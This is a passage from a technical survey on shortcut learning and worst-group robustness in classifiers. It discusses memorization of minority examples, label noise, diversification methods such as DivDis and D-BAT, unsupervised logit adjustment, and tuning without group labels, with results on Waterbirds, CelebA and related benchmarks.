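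Some images leave the error set without being memorized. The fully trained model classified 60% of new waterbirds on land correctly, so general features might explain why about 34 of the 56 training images left the error set, and memorization might explain the other 22. In Fazla and Hashemi's theory, how quickly a minority example recovers depends on the strength of its own core feature and shortcut, so members of one group may leave the error set at different times.

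*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for memorization inside a network. The network's accuracy on the two minority groups was 12 to 13 points higher for training images than for test images, while the gap for the majority groups was at most 1.4 points. The researchers then switched off the two or three channels (sets of weights that respond to one pattern) with the largest gradients for each group. This changed training accuracy by up to 12 points for a minority group, but by no more than 2.2 points for a majority group. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the channels stored details of particular images. However, the network was already unsure about many minority images, so almost any damage might have affected them more.

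### Why memorization lets the shortcut survive

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, explain the problem with a model in which each input has three parts:

$$x=(x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon).$$

The core input x_y depends on the class y, and the shortcut input x_a depends on an attribute a that usually matches the class. The factor γ makes the shortcut input larger, so it is learned faster. The last part, ε, is a list of random numbers that differ for every example and carry no information about the class. In the demonstration, γ is 5 and a matches the class in 90% of the training examples.

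Without the noise, the model learns the shortcut first and soon fits the majority. The remaining loss comes from the minority, and only the core input can reduce it, so the model eventually relies on the core input and does well on both groups. With the noise, the model can instead identify each minority example by its random numbers. The training loss then reaches zero while the model still uses the shortcut, which leaves no training signal for learning more about the core input.

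A simplified calculation shows why the number of exceptions matters. Let the core input equal y exactly and the shortcut input equal γa. Let every noise vector have squared length D and be at right angles to the others. With very weak weight decay, training favours the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Suppose that the core input contributes c to this margin and the shortcut contributes 1 − c on majority examples. On a minority example the shortcut counts against the right class, so the noise has to supply the missing 2(1 − c). For k minority examples, the sum of the squared weights is

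$$c^2+\frac{(1-c)^2}{\gamma^2}+\frac{4k(1-c)^2}{D}.$$

This is smallest when

$$c=\frac{B}{1+B},\qquad B=\frac{1}{\gamma^2}+\frac{4k}{D}.$$

The memorized noise does not help with a new minority example, so the margin on that example is only 2c − 1. If γ is 5 and D is 1,000, that margin is −0.58 with 56 exceptions, zero with 240 and +0.34 with 500. In each case, all the training exceptions have a margin of 1, so the training errors would not reveal the difference.

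Bayat and colleagues prove a related result for linear models trained on a growing dataset. If the noise is negligible, the model learns to rely only on the core input. If the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough to be learned faster than the core input, the model's predictions on new examples follow the shortcut with probability approaching 1. In both cases, the model classifies all the training examples correctly.

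The same problem can affect the final model even when the groups are known. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave every true group equal weight and varied the model's size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group in the test set, while networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%.

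Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend to learn solutions that require less memorization. In their simulation, 300 of the 3,000 training examples go against the shortcut. A model that used only the core inputs would misclassify about 476 examples (16%) because those inputs are noisy, so relying on the shortcut leaves fewer exceptions to memorize. Large models did worse than small ones in this simulation, but better when the majority and minority groups were equally large.

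### Memorization-aware training

Bayat and colleagues' remedy uses held-out predictions, which come from whichever of XRM's twin networks did not train on the example. Their method, memorization-aware training (MAT), adds the logarithm of the held-out probabilities to the new model's outputs during training:

$$\ell\big(\text{softmax}(f(x_i)+\log p^{\text{ho}}(\cdot\mid x_i)),\ y_i\big).$$

Here f is the new model's output, and p^ho is the held-out probability of each class, calibrated to account for how often the held-out predictions are right.

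Suppose the twins relied entirely on the background of the Waterbirds images. Land backgrounds appear behind 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, so for these images the added term would favour "landbird" by log(3,498/56), or about 4.1. The new model must overcome this handicap for every waterbird on land. The handicap is only about 1.7 for a landbird on water, because the imbalance between the two classes is smaller there. On each background, the term favours the correct label for majority images by the same amount. The term already contains the information from the background, so the new model would gain little by learning it again.

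Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much training on an example raises the model's confidence in that example's label. This effect was stronger for minority images in ordinary training, but MAT made it weaker overall and more equal between groups.

The researchers argue that adding a term to the outputs is more robust than reweighting examples. In a demonstration with 100 points, reweighting changed the path of training but not the final classifier, while adding a term changed both. But the demonstration's term grows with the model's weights, whereas the one in MAT is fixed. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that a model can train with MAT indefinitely without returning to the shortcut, and the researchers still stop training early.

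The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last two methods use group-labelled validation data, and the last also uses true groups in training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| XRM, then group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| MAT | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |
| MAT, labelled validation data | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
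| Group DRO, true groups | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

Without group labels, MAT does much better than ordinary training on the two image datasets, but averages slightly less than XRM followed by group DRO (79.8% against 80.4%). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the held-out predictions rather than from how MAT uses them.

### Rare examples and mislabelled ones

As XRM's results on Colored MNIST showed, held-out predictions don't distinguish minority examples from mislabelled ones. A waterbird on land has a label that contradicts the background, and so does a landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird.

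Suppose that a first model follows the shortcut perfectly and that a share η of the labels is flipped at random. With correlation strength ρ, the share of the error set that consists of correctly labelled minority examples is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)(1-\eta)}{(1-\rho)(1-\eta)+\rho\eta}.$$

At a correlation strength of 95%, correctly labelled minority examples make up 84% of the examples whose labels conflict with the shortcut if 1% of the labels are wrong, 50% if 5% are wrong and 32% if 10% are wrong. The share is lowest for the smallest group. With 10% of the labels wrong, about 350 landbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set would be labelled as waterbirds, compared with about 50 correctly labelled waterbirds on land.

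*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) measures how such errors affect methods that retrain only a network's last layer. One method, SELF, retrains that layer on the misclassified examples with the highest losses. Another, RAD, gives extra weight to examples that a heavily restricted first model misclassifies. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

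| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| RAD after correcting labels | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

SELF falls far below the 50% expected from random guessing because it selects mostly mislabelled images and so learns to swap the two classes. RAD loses less than five points on Colored MNIST even with 30% of the labels wrong. The Waterbirds experiment tests wrong labels but not rarity, because the retraining data came from the validation set, where the background does not predict the bird. The original network had also trained on clean labels.

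Stromberg and colleagues corrected the labels by replacing each one with the majority label among the images with the most similar features. This works if the features separate the classes well, but it could mislabel a small minority group. If 40 waterbirds on land form their own cluster near the landbirds, most of the 100 nearest neighbours of each will be landbirds, so the method will relabel all 40 as landbirds.

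Wrong labels also cause problems when the whole network trains on them. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, found that JTT and Learning from Failure performed worse than ordinary training as the share of wrong labels grew. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports that Learning from Failure collapsed on a version of Colored MNIST with only 1% random labels. In that version, all images in a class had the same colour, so the mislabelled images were the only exceptions the method could emphasize.

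Removing suspicious labels first does not solve the problem. Ahn and Yun tested several methods that do this, and the methods removed nearly all of about 5,000 wrong labels but also many of the minority examples. The methods were more likely to keep the true minority examples when these were given 50 times the usual weight. This required knowing which examples were in the minority, but it suggests that emphasizing the minority should come before removing wrong labels.

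Ahn and Yun therefore look for examples on which a biased first model is uncertain, whatever their labels. The model should be confident about a mislabelled landbird on land, which still looks like an ordinary landbird, but less confident about a waterbird on land, because the bird and the background suggest different labels. On Colored MNIST with 1% minority examples and 10% wrong labels, their method raised accuracy on balanced test data from 39.2% to 91.8%.

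Lee and colleagues (2022) give a theoretical reason for this approach in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*. They prove that, in a linear model with many features, highly uncertain examples tend to be those that lack the usual features of their class. Wrong labels are no more common among these examples than in the whole dataset, but they are more common among examples with high losses.

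Uncertainty helps identify minority examples only if the first model becomes less confident when the bird and background conflict. A model that used only the background would be as confident about a waterbird on land as about a landbird on land. Such a model would be ideal for a method that uses mistakes, but it would give no useful signal to one that uses uncertainty. Stromberg and colleagues report that Oh and colleagues' method kept its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds between 81.8% and 84.2% at every level of label noise, but did worse than RAD when there was no noise.

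### What happens when difficult examples are selected

Researchers who shrink training sets face a similar problem, because they often keep the examples that seem hardest. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) used ten datasets with known shortcuts to test whether five common selection scores also pick out minority examples.

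Three scores come from a model trained on the dataset:

- EL2N measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the label.
- Uncertainty measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes.
- Forgetting counts how often the model learns an example and later gets it wrong again.

The other two scores measure how far an example's features are from the centre of the nearest cluster or from the average of its class.

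Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked the examples by each score and calculated average precision, which is high if minority examples are near the top and equals their overall share if the ranking is random. EL2N and uncertainty did much better than random on the five datasets in the main comparison. Forgetting was less consistent. It reached 23.9% on Waterbirds, where a random ranking gives 4.7%, but only 35.9% on MetaShift, where a random ranking gives 30.4%. The distance scores were little help in finding minority examples on several realistic datasets. On a version of UrbanCars, distance from the class average gave 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for random.

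The researchers then trained networks on 40% of each dataset, balancing the classes as far as possible. The table gives the networks' worst-group accuracy when the training examples were chosen at random, by EL2N, or to balance the true groups.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | True groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 84.4% |
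| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

Training on the hardest examples gave better worst-group accuracy than training on random ones on six of the ten datasets, the same on one and worse on three. On CelebA, the easiest examples were far better than the hardest. A score that ranks minority examples highly can therefore still select a poor training set.

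Training on the hardest examples was especially unreliable when the subset was very small. On Waterbirds and a version of UrbanCars, Dharmasiri and colleagues also took the same number of images from each true group, so that only difficulty varied. The hardest images in each group gave results similar to or worse than random ones. This is compatible with the finding by Liu and colleagues that replacing JTT's error set with random images from the same groups changed almost nothing. JTT's final model still trained on the rest of the dataset, whereas a small subset of difficult images leaves out the typical examples from which a network could learn the core feature.

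Leaving out the hardest 3% of examples improved some of the worst results for small subsets. It could also remove most of a very small group, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, which make up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set.

### What each remedy costs when a group has a few dozen members

Held-out predictions are the most direct way to recover exceptions that a network would otherwise memorize. They require extra training, and when the data is split into two random halves, each network trains on only about 28 waterbirds on land. This need not hurt the first stage, which works better when the model fails on these images. But the final model still has only 56 different examples of the group to learn from, and it can memorize them no matter how accurately the method identified them.

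Discarding majority images makes the model less likely to memorize the minority ones. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that, for large models, this worked much better than giving minority images extra weight. But balancing the four Waterbirds groups at 56 images each leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. If the groups are inferred, some of the 56 images in the smallest group may not belong there.

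Early stopping needs no extra model, but each waterbird on land that the network fits lowers recall by 1.8 points, and it is hard to tell when to stop without group labels. The error set also has to stay fixed afterwards. When Liu and colleagues recalculated it from the final model every 20 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 88.6% when they recalculated it every 50. One likely reason is that minority images leave the set as soon as the extra weight has made the model fit them.

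Regularization, such as a strong penalty on large weights, can keep some exceptions in the error set for longer. But the model with the strong penalty still fitted 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Even when the true groups are known, such a penalty does not make a small group as easy to learn as a large one. In group DRO models that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds in 2019, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. A stronger penalty did not help their language model on MultiNLI.

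Kumar's test blurs the training images after training to look for signs of memorization rather than prevent it. But networks also memorize mislabelled images, so blurring should easily change their predictions on those images too.

None of these experiments shows how small a group can become before inference fails. Sagawa and colleagues varied the minority share but used known groups, and Stromberg and colleagues varied label noise without making the minority rare. A direct test would shrink a natural minority group from several hundred examples to a few dozen, at several levels of label noise, and measure the accuracy of both the guessed groups and the final model.

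## Training data in which the shortcut always holds

A minority group can be missing from the training data altogether, and then a first model's mistakes cannot point to it.

### Why reweighting fails when a group is absent

Reweighting treats the training set as a distorted sample of the test data and tries to undo the distortion. Let L_g be a model's average loss on group g, and let p_train(g) and p_test(g) be the group's shares of the two datasets. The test loss is then

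$$\sum_g p_{\text{test}}(g)\,L_g=\sum_g p_{\text{train}}(g)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(g)}{p_{\text{train}}(g)}\,L_g.$$

The fraction is the importance weight. If the four Waterbirds groups are equally common in the test data, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of 21.4 and each landbird on land gets 0.34. If only one waterbird on land remained, its weight would be about 1,200. If none remained, the formula would divide by zero, and the training set would have no waterbirds on land whose loss could be weighted.

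The formula therefore requires every test group to occur in training, as Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) note in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*. Perfect group labels do not remove this requirement. If both minority groups are missing, a model that uses only the background has zero loss on every remaining image, however those images are weighted. Methods that guess the groups fail for the same reason.

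Worst-group accuracy falls considerably when even one group is missing from the training data. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, trained models on a two-class Colored MNIST whose four groups made up 50%, 0%, 10% and 40% of the data. Group DRO reached 44.1% worst-group accuracy and resampling reached 16.3%, compared with 72.7% and 70.8% when colour was equally predictive but all four groups were present.

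Their own method, SCER, fell only from 73.0% to 59.6%. It uses group labels to compare the average features of images that share a class but differ in colour, then discourages the classifier from relying on that difference. SCER could still compute the difference because one class appeared in both colours. It could not do so if colour always matched the class.

### Training predictors to disagree

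When two features both predict the training labels perfectly, the labels can't show which is the core feature, so diversification methods try to learn both and choose later. They also use unlabelled images in which the shortcut sometimes points to the wrong class. They train several predictors to fit the labelled data but make different predictions on the unlabelled images. Someone then labels a few images to choose between the predictors.

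Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a version called DivDis. It trains one network with several output layers, or heads, to minimize

$$\sum_i L_{\text{CE}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy of each head f_i on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which is zero when one prediction gives no information about the other. The third keeps each head's class proportions close to an expected distribution p(y), so that no head puts every unlabelled image in one class.

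Suppose the four Waterbirds groups are equally common in the unlabelled images. If one head follows the background and another follows the bird, the mutual information between their predictions is zero. If both follow the background, it is log 2 (about 0.69), and it is the same if one head always predicts the opposite of the other. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because a head that reverses the background rule still uses only the background.

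DivDis chooses a head by collecting labels for the images on which the heads disagree most and keeping the head that classifies them most accurately. Most of the experiments used 16 labels. If one head followed the bird exactly and the other followed the background exactly, the label of a single image of a waterbird on land would be enough to choose between them.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a method called D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after another. The first is an ordinary ERM model. The second minimizes its loss on the labelled data plus α times the average of an agreement term over the unlabelled images:

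$$A(\tilde x)=-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big).$$

Here p₁(0) is the first network's probability for class 0 on the unlabelled image x̃, and the other probabilities are defined the same way. The sum in brackets is the chance that two classes would differ if one were drawn at random from each network's probabilities.

For a landbird on water, the first network might follow the background and give "waterbird" a probability of 95%. If the second network gives "waterbird" 90%, the sum is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14, and the term is 1.97. If it gives "landbird" 90%, the sum is 0.86 and the term is 0.15, so using the bird lowers the loss.

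For an unlabelled landbird on land, however, the second network can reduce the term from 1.97 to 0.15 by wrongly predicting a waterbird, because the first network gives "landbird" a probability of 95%. Only the labelled landbirds on land counteract this.

Diversification doesn't require the network to learn the shortcut first. If D-BAT's first network learned the core feature, the second might learn the shortcut, and the extra labels would then be used to select the first network. JTT keeps only its final model, so it has no alternative to select.

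### Results under complete correlation

Lee and colleagues removed every minority group from the training sets of Waterbirds, MultiNLI and four CelebA tasks. They trained the heads to disagree on the original validation data, without using its labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Class; shortcut | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird; background (Waterbirds) | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
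| Relation between sentences; negation (MultiNLI) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |
| Open mouth; lipstick (CelebA) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive; smiling (CelebA) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair; high cheekbones (CelebA) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup; big lips (CelebA) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

JTT reached 26.5% on Waterbirds and 40.5% on MultiNLI. Each class had only one group left, so Group DRO could do little more than balance the classes. It still beat DivDis on the wavy-hair task, as did ordinary training.

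The comparison favours DivDis because the other methods received neither the unlabelled images nor the 16 extra labels. Two other tests suggest that the disagreement training itself matters. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently on Waterbirds and used the labels to pick the better one, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%. In the second test, ordinary training and a method that retrains the last layer both did worse with 128 labelled images from the test setting than DivDis did with four.

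DivDis is less useful when the training data still includes some minority examples. On the original datasets, with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, it reached 85.6% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three datasets in which the shortcut always matched the label during training. One was Colored MNIST with a separate colour for each digit. The other two paired a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut, with a picture of clothing or a vehicle. In the test data, the shortcut was random. The unlabelled images that D-BAT uses came either from the test distribution or from a different one, mostly showing classes absent from the task.

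| Core feature; shortcut | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit; colour | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Clothing; digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicle; digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The 90.1% comes from an easier version with only five digits, on which ERM scored 27.1%. For vehicles, D-BAT was only eight points above chance when the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if the unlabelled images look too different from the labelled ones, the second network can learn to recognise them and disagree with the first only on those images, without learning a new feature for the labelled ones.

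Lee and colleagues found a smaller gain when they trained DivDis to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. A model can use a chest drain as a shortcut for this diagnosis, but the correlation was incomplete because only some patients with the condition already had one. The probability of ranking a diseased image above a healthy one rose from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and barely changed for those with one (0.904 to 0.902).

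### The mix of unlabelled images

The two methods measure diversity differently, and Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information theoretically the wrong measure. If the shortcut is wrong in every unlabelled image of a two-class problem, a predictor that uses the core feature and one that uses the shortcut always predict opposite classes. Their mutual information is then as high as possible, although they use different features.

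*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the measures used by D-BAT and DivDis suit different sets of unlabelled images. Let r be the share of these images in which the shortcut points to the right class, and suppose the first predictor follows the shortcut. D-BAT rewards the second predictor for disagreeing with the first on every image, which a predictor using the core feature would do only if r = 0. DivDis rewards independence, which in a balanced two-class problem means agreeing on half of the images. A predictor using the core feature would do this only if r = 1/2.

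A short calculation shows what happens to DivDis between these values. The second predictor fits the labelled data, so it should also agree with the first on the share r of unlabelled images in which the shortcut is right. To agree on half of all the images, it must follow the shortcut on a share

$$\frac{1/2-r}{1-r}$$

of those in which the shortcut is wrong. This is half of them at r = 0, a third at r = 0.25 and none at r = 0.5. Benoit and colleagues derive an equivalent result for linear classifiers in two dimensions, using a version of DivDis that trains its predictors in sequence.

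They then varied r in the pairs of digits and vehicles. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the mix moved away from the one that suited each method. Changing the weight of the disagreement term or the number of predictors did not recover the lost accuracy. As r approached 1, both methods fell to chance because the shortcut then held in the unlabelled images too.

The earlier DivDis and D-BAT scores came from data with ideal or nearly ideal mixes. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so r was 0.5, the ideal for DivDis, when it reached 82.4%. In the ten-digit version of Colored MNIST, random colours match the digit about 10% of the time, which is close to the ideal for D-BAT.

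But the wrong mix does not always cause failure. D-BAT reached 94.8% on clothing even though the digits in the unlabelled images were random, which also makes r equal to 0.5. A small α may have let the labelled data dominate wherever the shortcut was right. Measuring r is difficult for a user because it requires knowing the shortcut, or at least labelling enough images to estimate how often the first predictor is right.

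### The network's own preferences

Predictors can disagree with one another and all be wrong. Suppose there are four unlabelled images and all belong to class +. Seven predictors could label them as follows:

| Predictor | Labels |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | + + − − and − − + + |
| 3 and 4 | + − + − and − + − + |
| 5 and 6 | + − − + and − + + − |
| 7 | − − − − |

Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n unlabelled images, there can be 2n − 1 predictors of which any two agree on at most half of the images and none is right about more than half. Disagreement is therefore not enough unless the network also tends to find the core feature among the many rules that fit the data.

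To test how much the network matters, Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with different architectures and kinds of pretraining. They used Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in several visual styles, and Waterbirds with its minority groups removed. They always scored the better of the two predictors, so errors in choosing between them could not affect the results. The best network still beat the second-best by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was a poor guide to which network would do well.

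Training more predictors did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT stayed at 57.1% worst-group accuracy whether it trained two predictors or five, and DivDis fell from 49.4% to 48.4%.

The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two sets of five, which served as the true classes. They also chose two alternative labellings, one that a simple fully connected network learns easily and one that suits ResNet18, a common image network. The training set contained only images on which all three labellings agreed. In the unlabelled images, one alternative labelling was always wrong and the other was right half the time. The table gives D-BAT's test accuracy.

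| Labelling that is always wrong in the unlabelled images | Fully connected network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one easy for the fully connected network | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one easy for ResNet18 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network did well only when the rule it would learn first failed on the unlabelled images. D-BAT can still work when the first network learns the core feature, but if that network learns a shortcut, that shortcut must fail on the unlabelled images. Collecting images on which a different shortcut fails may not help.

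### Unsupervised logit adjustment

Tsirigotis and colleagues took a different approach that needs no extra images. Their method, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), works as follows:

1. Train a network on the training images without their labels, by teaching it to recognise two altered versions of the same picture. This is a form of self-supervised learning.
2. Freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features to predict the class. The class it predicts, b(x), stands in for the shortcut.
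3. Count how often each true class y occurs with each predicted class b, which gives an estimate p̂(y | b).
4. Train the final model, starting from the self-supervised network, with adjusted outputs

$$h(x)_y+\eta\log\hat p\big(y\mid b(x)\big).$$

5. Remove the added term when using the model.

h(x)_y is the final model's output for class y, and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the linear classifier follows colour on Colored MNIST, and 99% of the training images it labels "3" are 3s, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine digits. For these images, the added term favours "3" over any other digit by log(0.99/0.0011), or about 6.8. As in memorization-aware training, the final model then gains little by learning the shortcut again.

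This correction does not divide by a group's share, so it remains defined when a group is missing. But if the linear classifier were right about every training image, the added term alone would account for nearly all the labels, leaving little for the final model to learn from. The method therefore needs training examples that the linear classifier cannot fully account for.

### Missing combinations of shape and colour

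To test models on groups absent from training, Tsirigotis and colleagues built sMPI3D from photographs of a robot arm holding an object. The class is the object's shape and the shortcut is its colour, with six of each. In training, each shape appears in only two, three, four or five of the colours, while the test set contains all 36 combinations equally often.

Colour doesn't determine the class in this dataset. If each shape has three colours, each colour occurs with three shapes, so a model using colour alone would be right a third of the time. The network has to learn something about shape, but it can also learn that a blue object, for example, is never a cube. The table compares test accuracies with the share of test images whose combination of shape and colour occurred in training. Logit correction is an earlier method that trains its biased model alongside the final one.

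| Colours per shape | Combination seen in training | ERM | Group DRO | JTT | Logit correction | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 31.3% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 45.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 61.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 94.6% | 98.1% |

With two or three colours per shape, ordinary training scored slightly below the share of familiar combinations, as would a model that recognised those and failed on nearly all the others. Any improvement from group DRO or JTT over ordinary training was within the variation between runs. Logit correction clearly outperformed ordinary training only with five colours per shape. Even if uLA classified every familiar combination correctly, its scores imply that it also classified at least 39% of the new ones correctly with two colours per shape, 61%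 with three, 73% with four and 88% with five.

Finding the shortcut contributed little to this success. With three colours per shape, using the true colours instead of the linear classifier's predictions gave much better results. Tsirigotis and colleagues therefore credit uLA's improvement on this dataset to self-supervised pretraining and regard identifying the shortcut there as an open problem.

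The accuracy of linear classifiers on the self-supervised features supports this reading. With three colours per shape, such a classifier recognised the shape in 98.2% of held-out images with familiar combinations, whereas colour alone would allow only a third. It also scored 66.1% on the balanced test set, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training. It had evidently learned a good deal about shape, so it is a poor proxy for colour. On Colored MNIST with 1% minority examples, the corresponding figures were 98.9% and 27.0%, much closer to what a colour classifier would score.

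### A validation score without group labels

uLA also uses the linear classifier to choose training settings and decide which saved version of the final model to keep. It sorts the held-out images into cells according to their true class y and the linear classifier's prediction b, then averages the final model's accuracy over the cells:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y}\sum_{b}\text{accuracy on the images with true class } y \text{ and prediction } b,$$

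where K is the number of classes. If the linear classifier follows the shortcut, the cells in which y and b differ contain the minority examples. A model that fails on these gets a low score even if they are rare. For datasets with few classes, Tsirigotis and colleagues use the accuracy in the worst cell instead.

uLA used no group labels at any stage and reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, it started from a network pretrained with ImageNet labels instead of self-supervision.

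Tsirigotis and colleagues also tested how well the score predicts accuracy on balanced test data, using Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% minority examples. Across training runs, the correlation was 0.82 with the linear classifier and 0.69 with an ordinary network trained end to end on the labels. The second correlation is probably lower because such a network can memorize the minority examples.

The score fails in the same way as reweighting when the shortcut always holds. If the linear classifier follows the shortcut perfectly and the held-out images contain no exceptions, every cell with y ≠ b is empty. The remaining cells give only the average accuracy per class, and a model that uses only the shortcut gets a perfect score.

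## Choosing when to stop the first model without group labels

Even when a network learns the shortcut first, someone has to decide when to stop training it and collect its mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this choice for JTT on Waterbirds by training the first model for between 20 and 100 epochs. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower when it trained for fewer or more.

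The best number of epochs varies by dataset. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues got their best result from a first model trained for a single epoch. CelebA is much larger than Waterbirds, so one epoch there takes about 1,300 updates, compared with about 4,500 for 60 epochs on Waterbirds. Both models used a learning rate of 0.00001, and a higher rate would probably make the best stopping point come earlier.

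Pezeshki and colleagues reported that earlier methods reached 79% on Waterbirds with exact stopping and 68% without it. Ordinary training reached 61%, and group DRO with the true groups reached 87%. Exact stopping therefore recovered about 69% of group DRO's gain over ordinary training, and training without early stopping recovered about 27%.

### Tuning for average accuracy

JTT's settings include the stopping time, the number of copies of each misclassified example, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Liu and colleagues normally chose them all by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. They then repeated the search using average validation accuracy. They did the same for Learning from Failure and for CVaR DRO, which focuses on the examples that currently have the highest losses. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

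| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

All three methods in the table did worse than ordinary training when tuned for average accuracy. Ordinary training reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA when Liu and colleagues tuned it with group labels, and 66.4% and 54.3% when Pezeshki and colleagues tuned it without them.

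Average accuracy is a poor guide because it tends to be higher for the models that these methods are meant to improve on. On Waterbirds, the JTT model with 86.7% worst-group accuracy had an average accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 97.3% for ordinary training. These averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so the two minority groups together count for only 5%. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker penalties on large weights and longer training, both of which make it easier for a model to memorize the minority examples.

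Ordinary training depends much less on group labels for tuning than JTT and Learning from Failure do. When Pezeshki and colleagues tuned it with class labels instead, worst-group accuracy was unchanged on Waterbirds and fell by 0.8 points on CelebA, 4.1 on MultiNLI and 6.8 on CivilComments. The much larger losses for JTT and Learning from Failure may be partly due to tuning on average accuracy, which gives little weight to small classes as well as small groups.

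Joshi and colleagues report that a poor choice of settings can lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points, even within carefully chosen ranges. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the three with the best worst-group validation accuracy, then ran each one three times. Tuning a group-inference method takes especially long because each candidate first model normally needs its own final model. Joshi and colleagues found that checking the guessed groups directly reduced the computation for the search by a factor of about 100, but measuring the guesses' accuracy presumably still requires some examples with known groups.

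### How few labelled examples are enough

Labelling the groups in a validation set takes less work than labelling the training set, because the standard validation sets are two to ten times smaller. Liu and colleagues tested JTT with even fewer labels by tuning it on parts of the validation sets, and the next table shows the resulting worst-group test accuracy. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists the group sizes of the full sets. The counts for the smaller sets are estimated by assuming that every group shrank in proportion.

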